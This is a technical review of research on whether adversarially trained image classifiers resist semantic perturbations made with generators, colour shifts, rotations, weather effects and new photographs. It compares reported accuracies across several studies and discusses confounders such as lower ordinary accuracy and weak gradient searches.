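When a GAN-made image fools a robust classifier, its shape, colour and texture have usually all changed at once, so the failure doesn't show which kind of change the classifier can't handle. *Evaluating Robustness to Context-Sensitive Feature Perturbations of Different Granularities* (Dunn, Hanu and colleagues, 2020) separated coarse changes from fine ones by altering a generator's internal signals at different depths. In its tests, adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers were much more resistant than an ordinary one to changes in fine detail, but less resistant than it to changes in a picture's large-scale content.

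### Changing an image inside the generator

A generator turns its latent code into an image through a series of layers. Each layer computes a new set of numbers, called activations, from those of the layer before it. In trained generators, the early layers mostly determine which objects appear and where, so changing their activations can reshape a whole building. The later layers determine edges, colours and materials, and changing their activations may only alter the texture of the building's bricks.

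Write the generator as a chain of layers, $g = g_n \circ \dots \circ g_1$, where layer $g_i$ receives the activations $a_{i-1}$. Dunn and colleagues add a perturbation $p_i$ to each layer's output,

$$g_i'(a_{i-1}) = g_i(a_{i-1}) + p_i,$$

and pass the result on to the next layer. The finished image is

$$g'(z; p_0, \dots, p_n) = (g_n' \circ \dots \circ g_1')(z + p_0).$$

When every $p_i$ is zero, the image is the generator's unperturbed output. An attacker who uses only $p_0$ changes just the latent code, as Song and colleagues did, while one who uses only $p_n$ changes the pixels directly. The perturbations between $p_0$ and $p_n$ allow changes of intermediate scope.

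Activations vary over very different ranges. If one neuron normally varies between −1 and 1 and another between −0.1 and 0.1, adding 0.5 changes the first moderately but pushes the second far outside the range the next layer was trained on. Dunn and colleagues therefore measure the standard deviation $\sigma_i$ of every activation and add $p_i \odot \sigma_i$ instead of $p_i$, where $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. A perturbation of 1 then always shifts an activation by one standard deviation.

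The main experiments used BigGAN to generate images of 512 by 512 pixels. The generator has 18 points where a perturbation can be added. Dunn and colleagues ran the attack on all 18, then on the first, middle and last six separately.

### Finding a change that works

For each generated image, Dunn and colleagues picked a wrong label $t$ at random and used gradient descent on the perturbations to lower

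$$\max_j s_j(x) - s_t(x),$$

where $s_j(x)$ is the classifier's score for class $j$. This loss is zero once $t$ has the highest score. It doesn't keep the image recognisable, so the search also needs a limit on the size of the perturbation, which they measured as the Euclidean length of all the values of $p_0, \dots, p_n$ strung together. The limit started at 1. After every step they multiplied it by 1.03 and added 0.1, and they stopped when the classifier answered $t$. On this schedule the limit reaches 4.2 after about 19 steps, 36 after 75 and 141 after 119. A larger final size should mean a more robust classifier.

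In one example, the search turned an image that the classifier recognised as a volcano into one it classified as a goldfish. The coarse changes included a darker sky, an eruption of lava and a rocky outcrop in the foreground. The fine changes slightly flattened the curve of the volcano and adjusted the texture of the trees, rocks and cloud.

Five people judged the images. They first saw the unaltered image, and Dunn and colleagues dropped it unless a majority agreed that it showed the requested class. The judges who had accepted it then saw the altered version. If most of them thought it no longer showed that class, the attack counted as a failure, regardless of the classifier's prediction. The judges could also reply that an image was unclear or meaningless. Between 95 and 161 images remained for each combination of classifier and layers.

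### Coarse and fine changes have opposite results

Two of the four classifiers were adversarially trained ResNet50 networks. One came from *Robustness (Python Library)*, a software library by Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, and was trained with PGD in the $\ell_2$ norm. Eric Wong, Leslie Rice and Zico Kolter trained the other, "Fast", with a one-step attack in the $\ell_\infty$ norm at 4/255. The remaining two, an ordinary ResNet50 and the more accurate EfficientNet-B4, had no adversarial training. The last four columns give the average size of the perturbations that produced the chosen wrong label.

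| Classifier | Ordinary accuracy | All 18 layers | First six (coarse) | Middle six | Last six (fine) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, adversarial training ($\ell_2$) | 57.90% | 36 | 33 | 21 | 141 |
| ResNet50, adversarial training ("Fast") | 55.45% | 35 | 29 | 22 | 102 |
| ResNet50, normal training | 76.15% | 4.2 | 89 | 4.2 | 7.4 |
| EfficientNet-B4, normal training | 85.16% | 36 | 97 | 22 | 24 |

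Perturbation sizes are comparable only within a column, because the same size can have very different effects at different depths. In the last six layers, the perturbations needed to fool the adversarially trained networks were 14 to 19 times as large as those needed to fool the ordinary ResNet50. In the middle six layers they were about five times as large, but in the first six they were only about a third as large. Dunn and colleagues suggest that adversarial training teaches a network to ignore fine detail, which makes it depend more on coarse features that may be just as unreliable.

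They conclude that for coarse changes adversarial training is "not just unhelpful: it is counterproductive". That applies to an attacker who can use only the first six layers. When the attacker could use all 18, the ordinary ResNet50 was by far the easiest target because of its weakness to fine changes. EfficientNet did about three times as well as the adversarially trained networks in the first six layers, and as well as them in the middle six and with all 18, so a network can resist coarse changes and most finer ones without adversarial training. The adversarially trained networks did clearly better than EfficientNet only in the last six layers.

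None of the four classifiers was robust in absolute terms. With all layers available, the search succeeded on more than 80% of the starting images for each one, even though it had to produce one particular wrong label out of 999.

The paper appears to contain two errors. Its discussion of the last six layers refers to the "lower average magnitudes" needed against the adversarially trained networks, but the magnitudes in its table are higher, as its conclusion requires. It also gives the training radius of the $\ell_2$ network as 0.3, but the library's documentation lists the same robust accuracy, 35.16%, at a radius of 3.0, and a later paper from the same group gives the radius as 3. On a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, an $\ell_2$ distance of 3 is equivalent to changing every value by about 2/255, while 0.3 is equivalent to only 0.2/255, and a network trained at that smaller radius would hardly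 have counted as robust.

### How reliable are the sizes?

The recorded perturbations are larger than needed to fool the classifiers. Any change to the middle six layers is also permitted when all 18 can be changed, so the smallest perturbation that fools a classifier can't be larger with all 18. Yet the average recorded size for the $\ell_2$ network is 21 with the middle six and 36 with all 18, and the other adversarially trained network and EfficientNet have similar gaps. In these three cases, the all-layer sizes are too large by roughly 60% or more, probably because much of the perturbation went to activations that made little difference.

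Because the limit grows during the search, slow progress against a classifier may also lead to a large final perturbation even when a small one would have worked. If the search always reaches the limit, a size of 89 for the first six layers corresponds to about 104 steps, and a size of 33 to about 72. Part of the gap between the ordinary and the adversarially trained networks could therefore come from differences in how well their gradients guide the search.

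Ordinary accuracy is a confounder too. The adversarially trained networks were 18 to 21 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary ResNet50. Dunn and colleagues only used images that the classifier initially got right, but a less accurate network may be right by a smaller margin and so be easier to fool.

The judging was also somewhat uneven. Judges rejected 69 of 164 starting images in the first-six experiment on the "Fast" network, compared with 43 of 166 in the middle-six experiment, although the images came from the same list. The first-six result, one of the two that indicate harm, is therefore based on 95 images. The other, for the $\ell_2$ network, is based on 136 images and is consistent with it.

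On MNIST, Dunn and colleagues found that adversarial training made a network more robust to fine changes but had almost no effect on its robustness to coarse ones. They compared changes made in the first four layers of a smaller generator with changes made in its last four. They attribute the result for coarse changes to the simplicity of the digits, whose coarsest and finest features differ less. The training may also have been too mild to do harm. Its stated $\ell_2$ radius was 0.3, a fifth of what attacks on MNIST typically use, and it lowered ordinary accuracy by at most a point or two.

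### Tests with other generators

Yüksel, Stich and colleagues (2021), in *Semantic Perturbations with Normalizing Flows for Improved Generalization*, found a similar harm on CIFAR-10 with a different kind of generator. A normalising flow is a network $F$ in which every operation can run backwards. It turns an image into a latent code and back again without any loss, whereas a GAN can usually only approximate a given photograph. The attack can therefore start from a real, labelled test image $x$ and produce

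$$x' = F^{-1}(F(x) + \Delta),$$

where $\Delta$ is a small change to the latent code. Yüksel and colleagues tried random changes as well as changes found by a three-step gradient search. They tested ResNet-18 classifiers with different training, including PGD training at about 8/255.

| Training | Accuracy, random latent changes | Relative loss | Accuracy, searched latent changes | Relative loss |
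|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 90.5% | 4.8% | 58.8% | 38.2% |
| PGD on pixels | 76.9% | 9.4% | 36.2% | 57.3% |
| Random latent changes | 94.1% | 2.1% | 71.2% | 25.9% |
| Searched latent changes | 94.6% | 2.0% | 76.4% | 20.8% |

The relative losses imply ordinary accuracies of about 95% for the normal network and 85% for the PGD-trained one. Under the searched changes, the normal network lost about 36 percentage points and the PGD-trained network about 49, so the PGD-trained network did worse even allowing for its lower starting point. It also lost more under the random changes, 8 points against less than 5. Those changes involve no gradient search, so its larger loss there can't simply be a result of its gradients being easier to follow.

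These changes lie well outside the ball used in training. The changes found by search moved an image by an average of 4.61 in $\ell_2$ and 0.44 in $\ell_\infty$, compared with 1.13 and 0.03 for PGD. By an automatic measure of realism, the resulting images were much closer to the CIFAR-10 training set than PGD images. But no human raters judged what the images showed, and the method doesn't separate coarse from fine changes.

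Two earlier studies had less clear-cut results. In *Metrics and methods for robustness evaluation of neural networks with generative models*, Buzhinsky, Nerinovsky and Tripakis (2020) trained small classifiers to tell digits apart on MNIST, female from male faces on CelebA, and bedrooms from churches on LSUN, a collection of scene photographs. To make a classifier robust, they trained it on images with visible random noise, which takes less computation than adversarial training. This made the average distance to the nearest pixel perturbation more than five times as large on LSUN and more than three times as large on CelebA, but the distance to the nearest latent perturbation was about 5% shorter on both. On these two datasets, the latent distance tended to increase with ordinary accuracy instead.

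Robustness to pixel changes still had some effect. On those two datasets, the smallest latent changes that fooled the noise-trained classifiers were no larger, but they altered the images more, both in pixel distance and in how different they looked.

Lin, Lau and colleagues (2020), in *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness*, found that adversarial training on pixels helped slightly against changes made by a generator. They used StyleGAN to redraw photographs from ten broad ImageNet categories, trained ResNet-50 classifiers on the redrawn images, and attacked them with 50 steps of PGD on the latent codes. Adversarial training on pixels at 4/255 raised accuracy under this attack from 0.26% to 7.23%. Training on latent attacks raised it to 27.53%, but accuracy under pixel attacks was then only 0.25%.

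Ordinary accuracy may explain part of the disagreement. The table compares a normal classifier with a pixel-robust one in each experiment.

| Experiment | Ordinary accuracy, normal | Ordinary accuracy, robust | Accuracy under latent attack, normal | Accuracy under latent attack, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yüksel and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 95% | 85% | 58.8% | 36.2% |
| Buzhinsky and colleagues, LSUN | 98.0% | 93.5% | 47.3% | 36.7% |
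| Buzhinsky and colleagues, CelebA | 97.5% | 96.8% | 32.8% | 31.5% |
| Buzhinsky and colleagues, MNIST | 99.2% | 99.1% | 41.7% | 40.8% |
| Lin and colleagues, ImageNet subset | 74.7% | 73.3% | 0.26% | 7.23% |

Under latent attack, the robust classifier did much worse than the standard one when robust training had lowered ordinary accuracy by 4 to 10 points, and about as well or slightly better when the loss was small. Dunn and colleagues' ImageNet result fits this pattern, since their adversarially trained networks had lost the most accuracy. But five experiments with different generators, attacks and training methods can't establish that the accuracy loss is the cause. The depth of the change could instead explain the pattern, because StyleGAN's code feeds into every layer and so mixes coarse and fine changes. Adversarial training also helped when Dunn and colleagues allowed changes at all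 of BigGAN's layers.

The two explanations lead to different predictions for newer networks. The networks Dunn and colleagues tested had robust accuracies of 30% and 35%. The best now reach 71% on ImageNet under a stronger test. Repeating the layer experiment with a robust and a normal network of equal ordinary accuracy would show whether the weakness to coarse changes remains.

The benchmark *ImageNet-E* (2023) edits the background of a photograph and the size, position and direction of the object in it. Even a small change of background lowered classifiers' accuracy by 9.23% on average. Some of the networks designed for robustness, a group that included adversarially trained networks, did worse on the edited pictures than ordinary networks did.

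### Finding faults that researchers planted

It is hard to check whether an attack on an ordinary classifier has found a real weakness, because nobody knows in advance which features the classifier wrongly relies on. Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2021), in *Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks*, avoided this problem by deliberately training known weaknesses into classifiers. They retrained each ImageNet classifier on several hundred biased images so that, for instance, it would call an animal a wolf if the setting was snow and a husky if it was grass. They confirmed on separate images that each classifier had learned its bias.

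Then they ran the BigGAN attack on each network, using only the first six layers and requiring the wrong label to win by a set margin. They generated 200 images per network, 100 starting from each of the two classes, and counted how many visibly changed in the direction of the planted fault. For example, a network might label a husky on grass a "wolf" once the attack turned the ground white.

| First label, and its false cue | Second label, and its false cue | Fault visible, starting from the first class | Fault visible, starting from the second class |
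|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf: snow | Husky: grass | 68% | 36% |
| Palace: clear sky | Castle: cloudy sky | 67% | 73% |
| Screen: switched on | Monitor: switched off | 48% | 32% |
| Screwdriver: slopes down | Ballpoint pen: slopes up | 21% | 9% |
| Coffee mug: handle on the right | Cup: handle on the left | 15% | 16% |
| Alp: strong colours | Volcano: weak colours | 94% | 88% |
| German shepherd: tongue in | Golden retriever: tongue out | 25% | 34% |
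| Orange: leaves present | Lemon: no leaves | 69% | 11% |

The attack found faults involving colour, sky and setting much more often than faults involving the direction of a handle or a slope. The generator, BigGAN, may be the reason. It could easily remove the leaves around an orange but rarely added leaves to a lemon, probably because it seldom draws lemons that way. A classifier could have a serious fault that this attack would miss because the generator can't draw the images that would expose it.

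Dunn and colleagues argue that pixel perturbations would reveal none of these faults, since they are too small to replace grass with snow. That seems right, but the researchers judged the images themselves, knowing which fault to look for. The percentages also lack a baseline, because the researchers didn't count how often skies or backgrounds changed when the classifier had no planted fault. They did run the attack on the normal EfficientNet-B4 with the same pairs of classes. It produced at least 200 failing images for every pair, and these followed no such simple pattern.

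They also measured the distance between 1,000 starting images and their altered versions. Every distance exceeded the usual limits for pixel attacks on ImageNet, which they give as 3 in $\ell_2$ and 16/255 in $\ell_\infty$. Many were close to 1.0 in $\ell_\infty$, meaning that at least one pixel value had changed by almost its full range.

The two adversarially trained ResNet50s from the 2020 experiments were tested on images made to fool a normal classifier, to see whether pixel robustness would prevent the same mistakes. The table shows how many of these images the robust networks classified correctly.

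| Images made to fool | Kind of change | $\ell_2$ network | "Fast" network |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B4 | Pixel perturbation | 56% | 53% |
| EfficientNet-B4 | First six generator layers | 27% | 24% |
| Normal ResNet50 | Pixel perturbation | 36% | 32% |
| Normal ResNet50 | First six generator layers | 25% | 22% |

The robust networks scored only about two points lower on the pixel perturbations made against EfficientNet than on ordinary photographs, but less than half as well on the generator's images. Adversarial training evidently corrects many of the mistakes that pixel attacks exploit, but fewer of those that coarse changes exploit.

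These figures shouldn't be read as failure rates, because Dunn and colleagues estimate from their earlier human study that about 80% of such images keep their original class. Even a perfect classifier would therefore score only about 80% against the requested labels. They also don't report how the robust networks did on the generated images before any change, so some of the errors may arise because BigGAN's images are harder to recognise than photographs. They tested no other normal network in the same way, so the comparison can't show whether adversarial training helped or hurt.

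### Retuning the generator for each photograph

*Adversarial Pivotal Tuning*, or APT, changes the generator's weights instead of its activations. Christensen, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Neural Network Robustness via Adversarial Pivotal Tuning*, start from a real ImageNet photograph and search for the latent code with which a generator called StyleGAN-XL comes closest to reproducing it. They then fix that code and adjust the weights to minimise

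$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} + \lambda_{\text{CE}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \lambda_{\text{PG}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{PG}}.$$

The first term keeps the image close to the photograph, both in pixels and by a measure of how similar two pictures look. The second rewards images that the classifier gives a randomly chosen wrong label, and the third rewards images that StyleGAN-XL's discriminators classify as real. The search takes about five minutes per image and stops when the distance from the photograph reaches a limit, usually 0.2. The changes are often small but easy to describe, such as a missing eye on a mantis or a different colour on a crab's tail.

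The attack lowered the accuracy of PRIME-ResNet50 from 77.1% to 57.7% and that of FAN-ViT from 83.6% to 62.0%. Both networks are robust to noise, blur and similar damage, but PRIME-ResNet50 isn't locally robust, since PGD reduces its accuracy to 2.4%. These results therefore provide little evidence about adversarially trained classifiers.

Part of the loss in accuracy may also come from the generator's redrawing of the photographs. On images made to fool FAN-ViT, the accuracy of a different network, RegNet, fell from 83.7% to 53.0%, a larger drop than FAN-ViT's. If the fooling term caused most of the loss, FAN-ViT's accuracy should have fallen the most. Christensen and colleagues don't report accuracy on photographs that the generator redrew without trying to fool a classifier, so the size of this effect is unknown.

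In a study with 25 participants and 40 photographs, people gave the correct label for 90% of the APT images and 95% of the originals. They did so for only 12.5% of the images made with Lin and colleagues' latent attack, run with StyleGAN-XL. Lin and colleagues used a different generator in their own experiments, so the result doesn't transfer directly. But it is a reason for caution about the accuracies that Lin, Yüksel and Buzhinsky and their colleagues measured, since nobody checked the labels of those images.

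Christensen and colleagues also fine-tuned PRIME-ResNet50 on 50,000 attacked training images and then attacked it again.

| Fine-tuning images | Accuracy under APT | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.7% | 2.4% |
| APT | 60.2% | 2.5% |
| PGD | 51.2% | 3.0% |

Fine-tuning on PGD images lowered accuracy under APT by 6.5 points. This adds little evidence that pixel robustness does harm, because the network gained almost none. The fine-tuning used only a fixed set of attacked images, and the drop could be a side effect of training on noisy pictures.

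*Semantic Image Attack for Visual Model Diagnosis* (2023) ran a similar experiment on faces. It took a classifier that detects eyeglasses in CelebA photographs and fine-tuned separate versions for one round, each on 30,000 images from a single attack. Fine-tuning on the paper's semantic attack also protected the classifier against PGD, but fine-tuning on PGD images gave no comparable protection against the semantic attack. The semantic attack changes the face and also adds pixel noise, so fine-tuning on it covered both kinds of change, while PGD adds only noise.

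## Does it carry over to rotations, weather effects and newly collected photographs?

Few of the generator experiments included a check of what the altered images showed. Rotating a photograph, recolouring it or adding snow to it leaves much less doubt about the label, and researchers can test many classifiers this way without first training a generator. Compared with normal training, adversarial training helps against some of these changes, makes little difference against others and occasionally makes results worse.

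### Rotations and shifts

Engstrom and colleagues let an attacker rotate an image by up to 30 degrees and shift it by up to about a tenth of its size, which is three pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They tried all 775 combinations of 31 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts, and counted an image as correct only if the classifier got every combination right.

| Network | Unchanged images | One random change | Worst shift | Worst rotation | Worst combination |
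|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, normal training | 99.3% | 94.2% | 89.8% | 71.0% | 26.0% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 98.7% | 88.0% | 34.1% | 72.0% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10, normal training | 92.6% | 60.9% | 66.2% | 24.7% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 80.2% | 58.3% | 59.0% | 21.0% | 6.0% |

On MNIST, adversarial training made the network far worse at classifying shifted digits. The two MNIST networks are within a point of each other in accuracy on unchanged digits, so a loss of ordinary accuracy can't explain this result, though it might explain some of the harm seen with generators. Rotations alone affected both networks about equally.

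On CIFAR-10, adversarial training against pixel perturbations made hardly any difference to robustness against shifts and rotations. Under the worst shift, the normal network kept 71% of its ordinary accuracy and the adversarially trained one kept 74%. Under the worst rotation, they kept 27% and 26%. When Engstrom and colleagues combined pixel perturbations with rotations and shifts, the total loss in accuracy was roughly the sum of the separate losses, which also suggests that the two weaknesses are separate. They didn't test an adversarially trained ImageNet network.

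They also searched for rotations and shifts that cause misclassification by following the gradient for 200 steps, but this gave misleading comparisons. On MNIST, the normal network kept 79.8% accuracy under the gradient search and the adversarially trained one kept 81.2%, so they looked equally robust. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 62.7% and 33.2%, which suggested that adversarial training had done great harm, although the adversarially trained network did slightly better under the exhaustive search. The loss rises and falls many times as an image turns or moves, so a gradient search easily gets stuck. Many of the comparisons made with generators also relied on gradient searches, so they could contain similar errors.

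Training on these changes can make networks more robust to them. Engstrom and colleagues trained on the worst of ten random rotations and shifts of each image, then classified each test image by a vote over the network's predictions on several randomly rotated and shifted copies. Accuracy under the worst combination of rotation and shift rose from 26% to 98% on MNIST, from 3% to 82% on CIFAR-10 and from 31% to 56% on ImageNet.

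### Colour shifts

Hosseini and Poovendran (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, changed colours while keeping shapes and brightness the same. They described each pixel by its hue $H$ (the position on the colour wheel), its saturation $S$ (how colourful it is) and its value $V$ (how bright it is), each between 0 and 1. The attack changes every pixel of an image by the same two numbers:

$$H' = (H + \delta_H) \bmod 1, \qquad S' = \min(1, \max(0,\, S + \delta_S)), \qquad V' = V.$$

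The attacker tries up to 1,000 random pairs $(\delta_H, \delta_S)$ and stops at the first one that fools the classifier. The saturation shift starts at zero and its permitted range grows with each attempt, so the attacker tries the more natural-looking images first.

On CIFAR-10, the attack lowered the accuracy of a normally trained VGG16 network from 93.6% to 5.7%, and that of Madry and colleagues' adversarially trained network from 87.3% to 8.4%. Adversarial training gave almost no protection, although the comparison is imperfect because the two networks have different designs. A VGG16 trained on randomly recoloured images was still 69.1% accurate under the attack.

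Hosseini and Poovendran didn't ask people to label the recoloured images. Recolouring probably changes few CIFAR-10 labels, since a frog is still a frog in any colour, but the images do look edited. In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) ran a study in which 346 participants could tell that ImageNet pictures from three colour attacks had been edited. Their definition of an unrestricted adversarial example requires the editing to be hard to notice, which excludes such pictures. Dunn and colleagues' wider definition would include a purple frog.

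### Attacks that the training did not include

A rotation has one adjustable number and a colour shift has two. Adversarial training has a better chance of carrying over to attacks with thousands of adjustable numbers, because they are more like pixel perturbations. In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained ResNet-50 networks on 100 ImageNet classes, each against one type of attack, and then tested them against five types. Three were pixel perturbations under different norms. The fourth changed the numbers that the JPEG format uses to store an image, and the fifth, an elastic attack, warped the image.

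Training against one type of attack sometimes reduced robustness to another. Training against strong elastic attacks raised accuracy under those attacks but lowered it under the other four types. Compared with $\ell_\infty$ training, $\ell_2$ training gave slightly less protection against $\ell_\infty$ attacks and more against all the other types.

The same group added attacks that draw fog, snow and a striped pattern called Gabor noise over the image. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) scored each network against each attack at six strengths:

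$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{sum of the network's accuracies at the six strengths}}{\text{sum of the best accuracies from training on that attack}}.$$

For fog, the best accuracies add up to 449.6, so a network whose accuracies add up to 224.8 scores 50. The last column below gives the average score over six attacks that none of these networks was trained on: JPEG, elastic, fog, snow, Gabor noise and pixel changes in the $\ell_1$ norm.

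| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Score against $\ell_\infty$ attacks | Mean score against the six new attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| $\ell_\infty$, 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| $\ell_\infty$, 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| $\ell_\infty$, 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| $\ell_2$, 9.4 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |

Mild $\ell_\infty$ training tripled the score against new attacks and lowered ordinary accuracy by less than three points, which is one of the most favourable results for pixel robustness. Training at larger limits kept improving the $\ell_\infty$ score up to 16/255 but reduced the score against new attacks, so a developer who tested only with $\ell_\infty$ attacks would have chosen a network that was weaker against new ones. Still, even the network trained at 32/255 scored more than twice as high against new attacks as the normal network.

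Some of the gain is unsurprising, since the $\ell_1$ and JPEG attacks are similar to ordinary pixel perturbations. But $\ell_2$ training also substantially improved the scores against elastic warping, snow and Gabor noise. Fog, the one exception, brightens broad areas of a picture, which is a low-frequency change. This fits Huang and colleagues' finding that adversarial training mainly reduces sensitivity to high frequencies, though a single exception is weak evidence.

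### ImageNet-UA

A 2023 revision of *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, by Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, expanded this test, ImageNet-UA, to all 1,000 ImageNet classes and replaced the score with plain accuracy under attack. Four of the test's eight main attacks are JPEG, elastic, snow and Gabor noise. Of the other four, "wood" overlays tree rings, "glitch" greys the picture and shifts the colours within horizontal bars, "kaleidoscope" overlays coloured polygons, and "pixel" breaks the picture into coarse blocks.

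In a check on 200 classes, four raters labelled each image. Their majority vote was correct for 95.4% of the original images and about 91% of the attacked ones, so the attacks rarely made the correct class unrecognizable. Accuracy was lowest for the Glitch attack, at 80.2%.

The table gives accuracy under each attack. The first three networks are ResNet-50s. The fourth, DINOv2, is a large vision transformer trained on a huge collection of unlabelled images, without adversarial training.

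| Attack | Normal | $\ell_\infty$ training, 8/255 | $\ell_2$ training, 5 | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1% | 54.5% | 56.1% | 86.1% |
| JPEG | 0.0% | 6.9% | 39.7% | 14.3% |
| Elastic | 4.4% | 11.8% | 11.9% | 42.6% |
| Wood | 6.3% | 23.9% | 19.4% | 39.7% |
| Glitch | 0.4% | 14.4% | 12.2% | 17.7% |
| Kaleidoscope | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 46.2% |
| Pixel | 0.3% | 5.2% | 9.7% | 17.2% |
| Snow | 0.1% | 15.6% | 15.4% | 14.2% |
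| Gabor | 0.9% | 1.2% | 2.5% | 29.9% |
| Average of the eight | 1.6% | 10.0% | 13.9% | 27.7% |

Adversarial training clearly helped against six of the eight attacks, even though it lowered these networks' accuracy on ordinary images by 20 points or more. It did almost nothing against the other two, kaleidoscope and Gabor noise. The protection was modest, since both adversarially trained networks failed on most images under every attack.

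Newer designs do better. An adversarially trained ConvNeXt averages 22.3% accuracy over the eight attacks, against 9.7% for a normal ConvNeXt of about the same size. Its ordinary accuracy is 76.1%, the same as the normal ResNet-50's. In the equivalent test on CIFAR-10, networks trained at 4/255 on 50 million generated images averaged 51.5%, and a normal network averaged 7.4%.

DINOv2 has the highest average without any adversarial training. Kaufmann and colleagues conclude that a network can resist unforeseen attacks without resisting pixel perturbations. In their follow-up test at a limit of 4/255, however, DINOv2's accuracy fell from 15.3% under PGD to 0.0% under stronger attacks from AutoAttack, while the adversarially trained ResNet-50 fell only from 38.9% to 33.8%. The eight ImageNet-UA attacks also search with PGD, so a stronger search might lower DINOv2's 27.7% average considerably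 and weaken that conclusion.

### Random noise, blur and weather

In all these tests, an attacker looks for the snowflakes or warp most likely to fool the classifier. ImageNet-C instead uses random effects, such as ordinary snow, blur and camera noise, that aren't chosen to exploit a classifier's weak points. It tests classifiers on these effects, called common corruptions, at several levels of severity. Its score measures error, so lower is better.

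Kaufmann and colleagues tested the same ResNet-50s on ImageNet-C. They also tested the networks on their own eight effects, with both random settings and settings chosen to fool the network.

| ResNet-50 | Ordinary accuracy | Eight effects, random | Eight effects, worst case | ImageNet-C error score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 76.1% | 55.2% | 1.6% | 76.7 |
| $\ell_2$ training, 5 | 56.1% | 43.2% | 13.9% | 89.0 |
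| $\ell_\infty$ training, 8/255 | 54.5% | 40.6% | 10.0% | 85.1 |

The normal network is ahead by 12 to 15 points when the settings are random, but the adversarially trained networks are ahead by 8 to 12 points when an attacker chooses the settings. The normal network is therefore the better choice for ordinary bad weather, and an adversarially trained network is better if the concern is an attacker who imitates bad weather.

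The adversarially trained networks start from a much lower accuracy, though, which accounts for their worse results on the random effects. Those effects lower the normal network's accuracy by 21 points and the others' by 13 or 14. The normal network keeps 73% of its ordinary accuracy, the $\ell_2$ one 77% and the $\ell_\infty$ one 74%. Adversarial training may not have made these networks more sensitive to random effects, but it made them less accurate in general, so they still make more mistakes.

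By contrast, AugMix, a training method that mixes randomly altered copies of each image, improved the ImageNet-C score to 65.7 and accuracy on the random effects to 59.1%, but raised worst-case accuracy only to 3.5%.

Pixel robustness carries over better on CIFAR-10. Croce and colleagues tested dozens of networks from RobustBench on CIFAR-10-C, a set of corrupted CIFAR-10 images, and found that robust networks tended to be significantly more accurate than the standard network, particularly those trained in the $\ell_2$ norm. The strength of the training may partly explain the difference. The $\ell_\infty$ ResNet-50 above was trained at twice the usual ImageNet limit and lost over 20 points of ordinary accuracy, far more than a typical robust CIFAR-10 network.

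An average over many severities can also hide sudden failures. In *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think Under Different Degrees*, Li, Hong and colleagues (2023) added increasing amounts of random noise to MNIST digits. The small networks that did best with noise of standard deviation 0.32 had their average accuracy fall by more than 10% when the noise rose to 0.40. None of them had adversarial training, but the result suggests that robustness at one severity may not extend to the next.

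### New photographs and other sources

New photographs of the same kinds of object are enough to make classification harder, even without corruption or an attack. CIFAR-10.1 is a new test set built to resemble the original CIFAR-10, and CINIC-10 covers the same ten classes with images from another source. Croce and colleagues tested the RobustBench networks on both.

Accuracy under shift is the share of new photographs that a classifier gets right, and robust accuracy under shift is the share it still gets right when their pixels are changed slightly to fool it. Robust accuracy under shift therefore doesn't measure whether robustness to small pixel changes helps a classifier cope with the move from old photographs to new ones.

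Both measures rose with robust accuracy on the original CIFAR-10. Croce and colleagues report that their conclusions broadly agree with those of Taori and colleagues, who studied many ImageNet networks under such shifts, including some robust ones. A developer who picks the most robust network on the original test set will therefore probably also get one of the better ones on new photographs.

Robust accuracy can drop on new photographs even if it correlates with robust accuracy on the old ones. Suppose three networks have robust accuracies of 50%, 60% and 70% on the old photographs and 35%, 45% and 55% on the new ones. The correlation is perfect, but each network's robust accuracy is 15 points lower on the new photographs.

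Pixel robustness may not be the cause of the higher accuracy on new photographs. Among the RobustBench networks, those with higher robust accuracy often have higher ordinary accuracy too, and this alone could explain why they do better.

*On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives some support to the explanation from ordinary accuracy. Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues used seven methods to adapt a vision transformer, pretrained on 14 million images, to new tasks, and measured its robustness repeatedly during the process. On Caltech256, a set of object photographs, ordinary accuracy climbed to about 90% within 1,000 training steps. Accuracy under PGD at a very small limit of 1/255 rose to about 25% by step 400, then fell to about 10%.

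They also adapted the network to one style of picture, such as photographs, and tested it on others, such as sketches. Accuracy on the unfamiliar styles closely followed ordinary accuracy, with no such decline. Resistance to pixel changes and accuracy under shift therefore don't always change together. These networks had no adversarial training, so the study can't show what it would add to a large pretrained network.

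Pretraining doesn't guarantee accuracy under shift either. Li, Hong and colleagues found that CLIP, a network pretrained on a very large dataset, could lose disproportionately more accuracy than networks trained from scratch under mild shifts of a kind rare in its training images.

If a classifier may decline to answer, a simple way to screen out unfamiliar images is to reject those on which its confidence is low. Croce and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 networks, using images of house numbers, textures and objects from CIFAR-100. The $\ell_\infty$-robust networks were worse than the normal network at telling these images apart from CIFAR-10 images, while the $\ell_2$-robust networks did about as well as the normal one.

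### Where the benefit appears

The table sorts the changes by how adversarially trained networks compare with normal ones.

| Effect of adversarial training | Changes |
|---|---|
| Positive | Worst-case snow, wood, glitch, JPEG, elastic and pixel attacks; random corruptions on CIFAR-10 |
| Little or none | Rotations and shifts on CIFAR-10; colour shifts; worst-case fog; kaleidoscope and strong Gabor noise |
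| Negative | Shifts on MNIST; random corruptions on ImageNet, largely because ordinary accuracy is lower |
| Unclear | Newly collected photographs |

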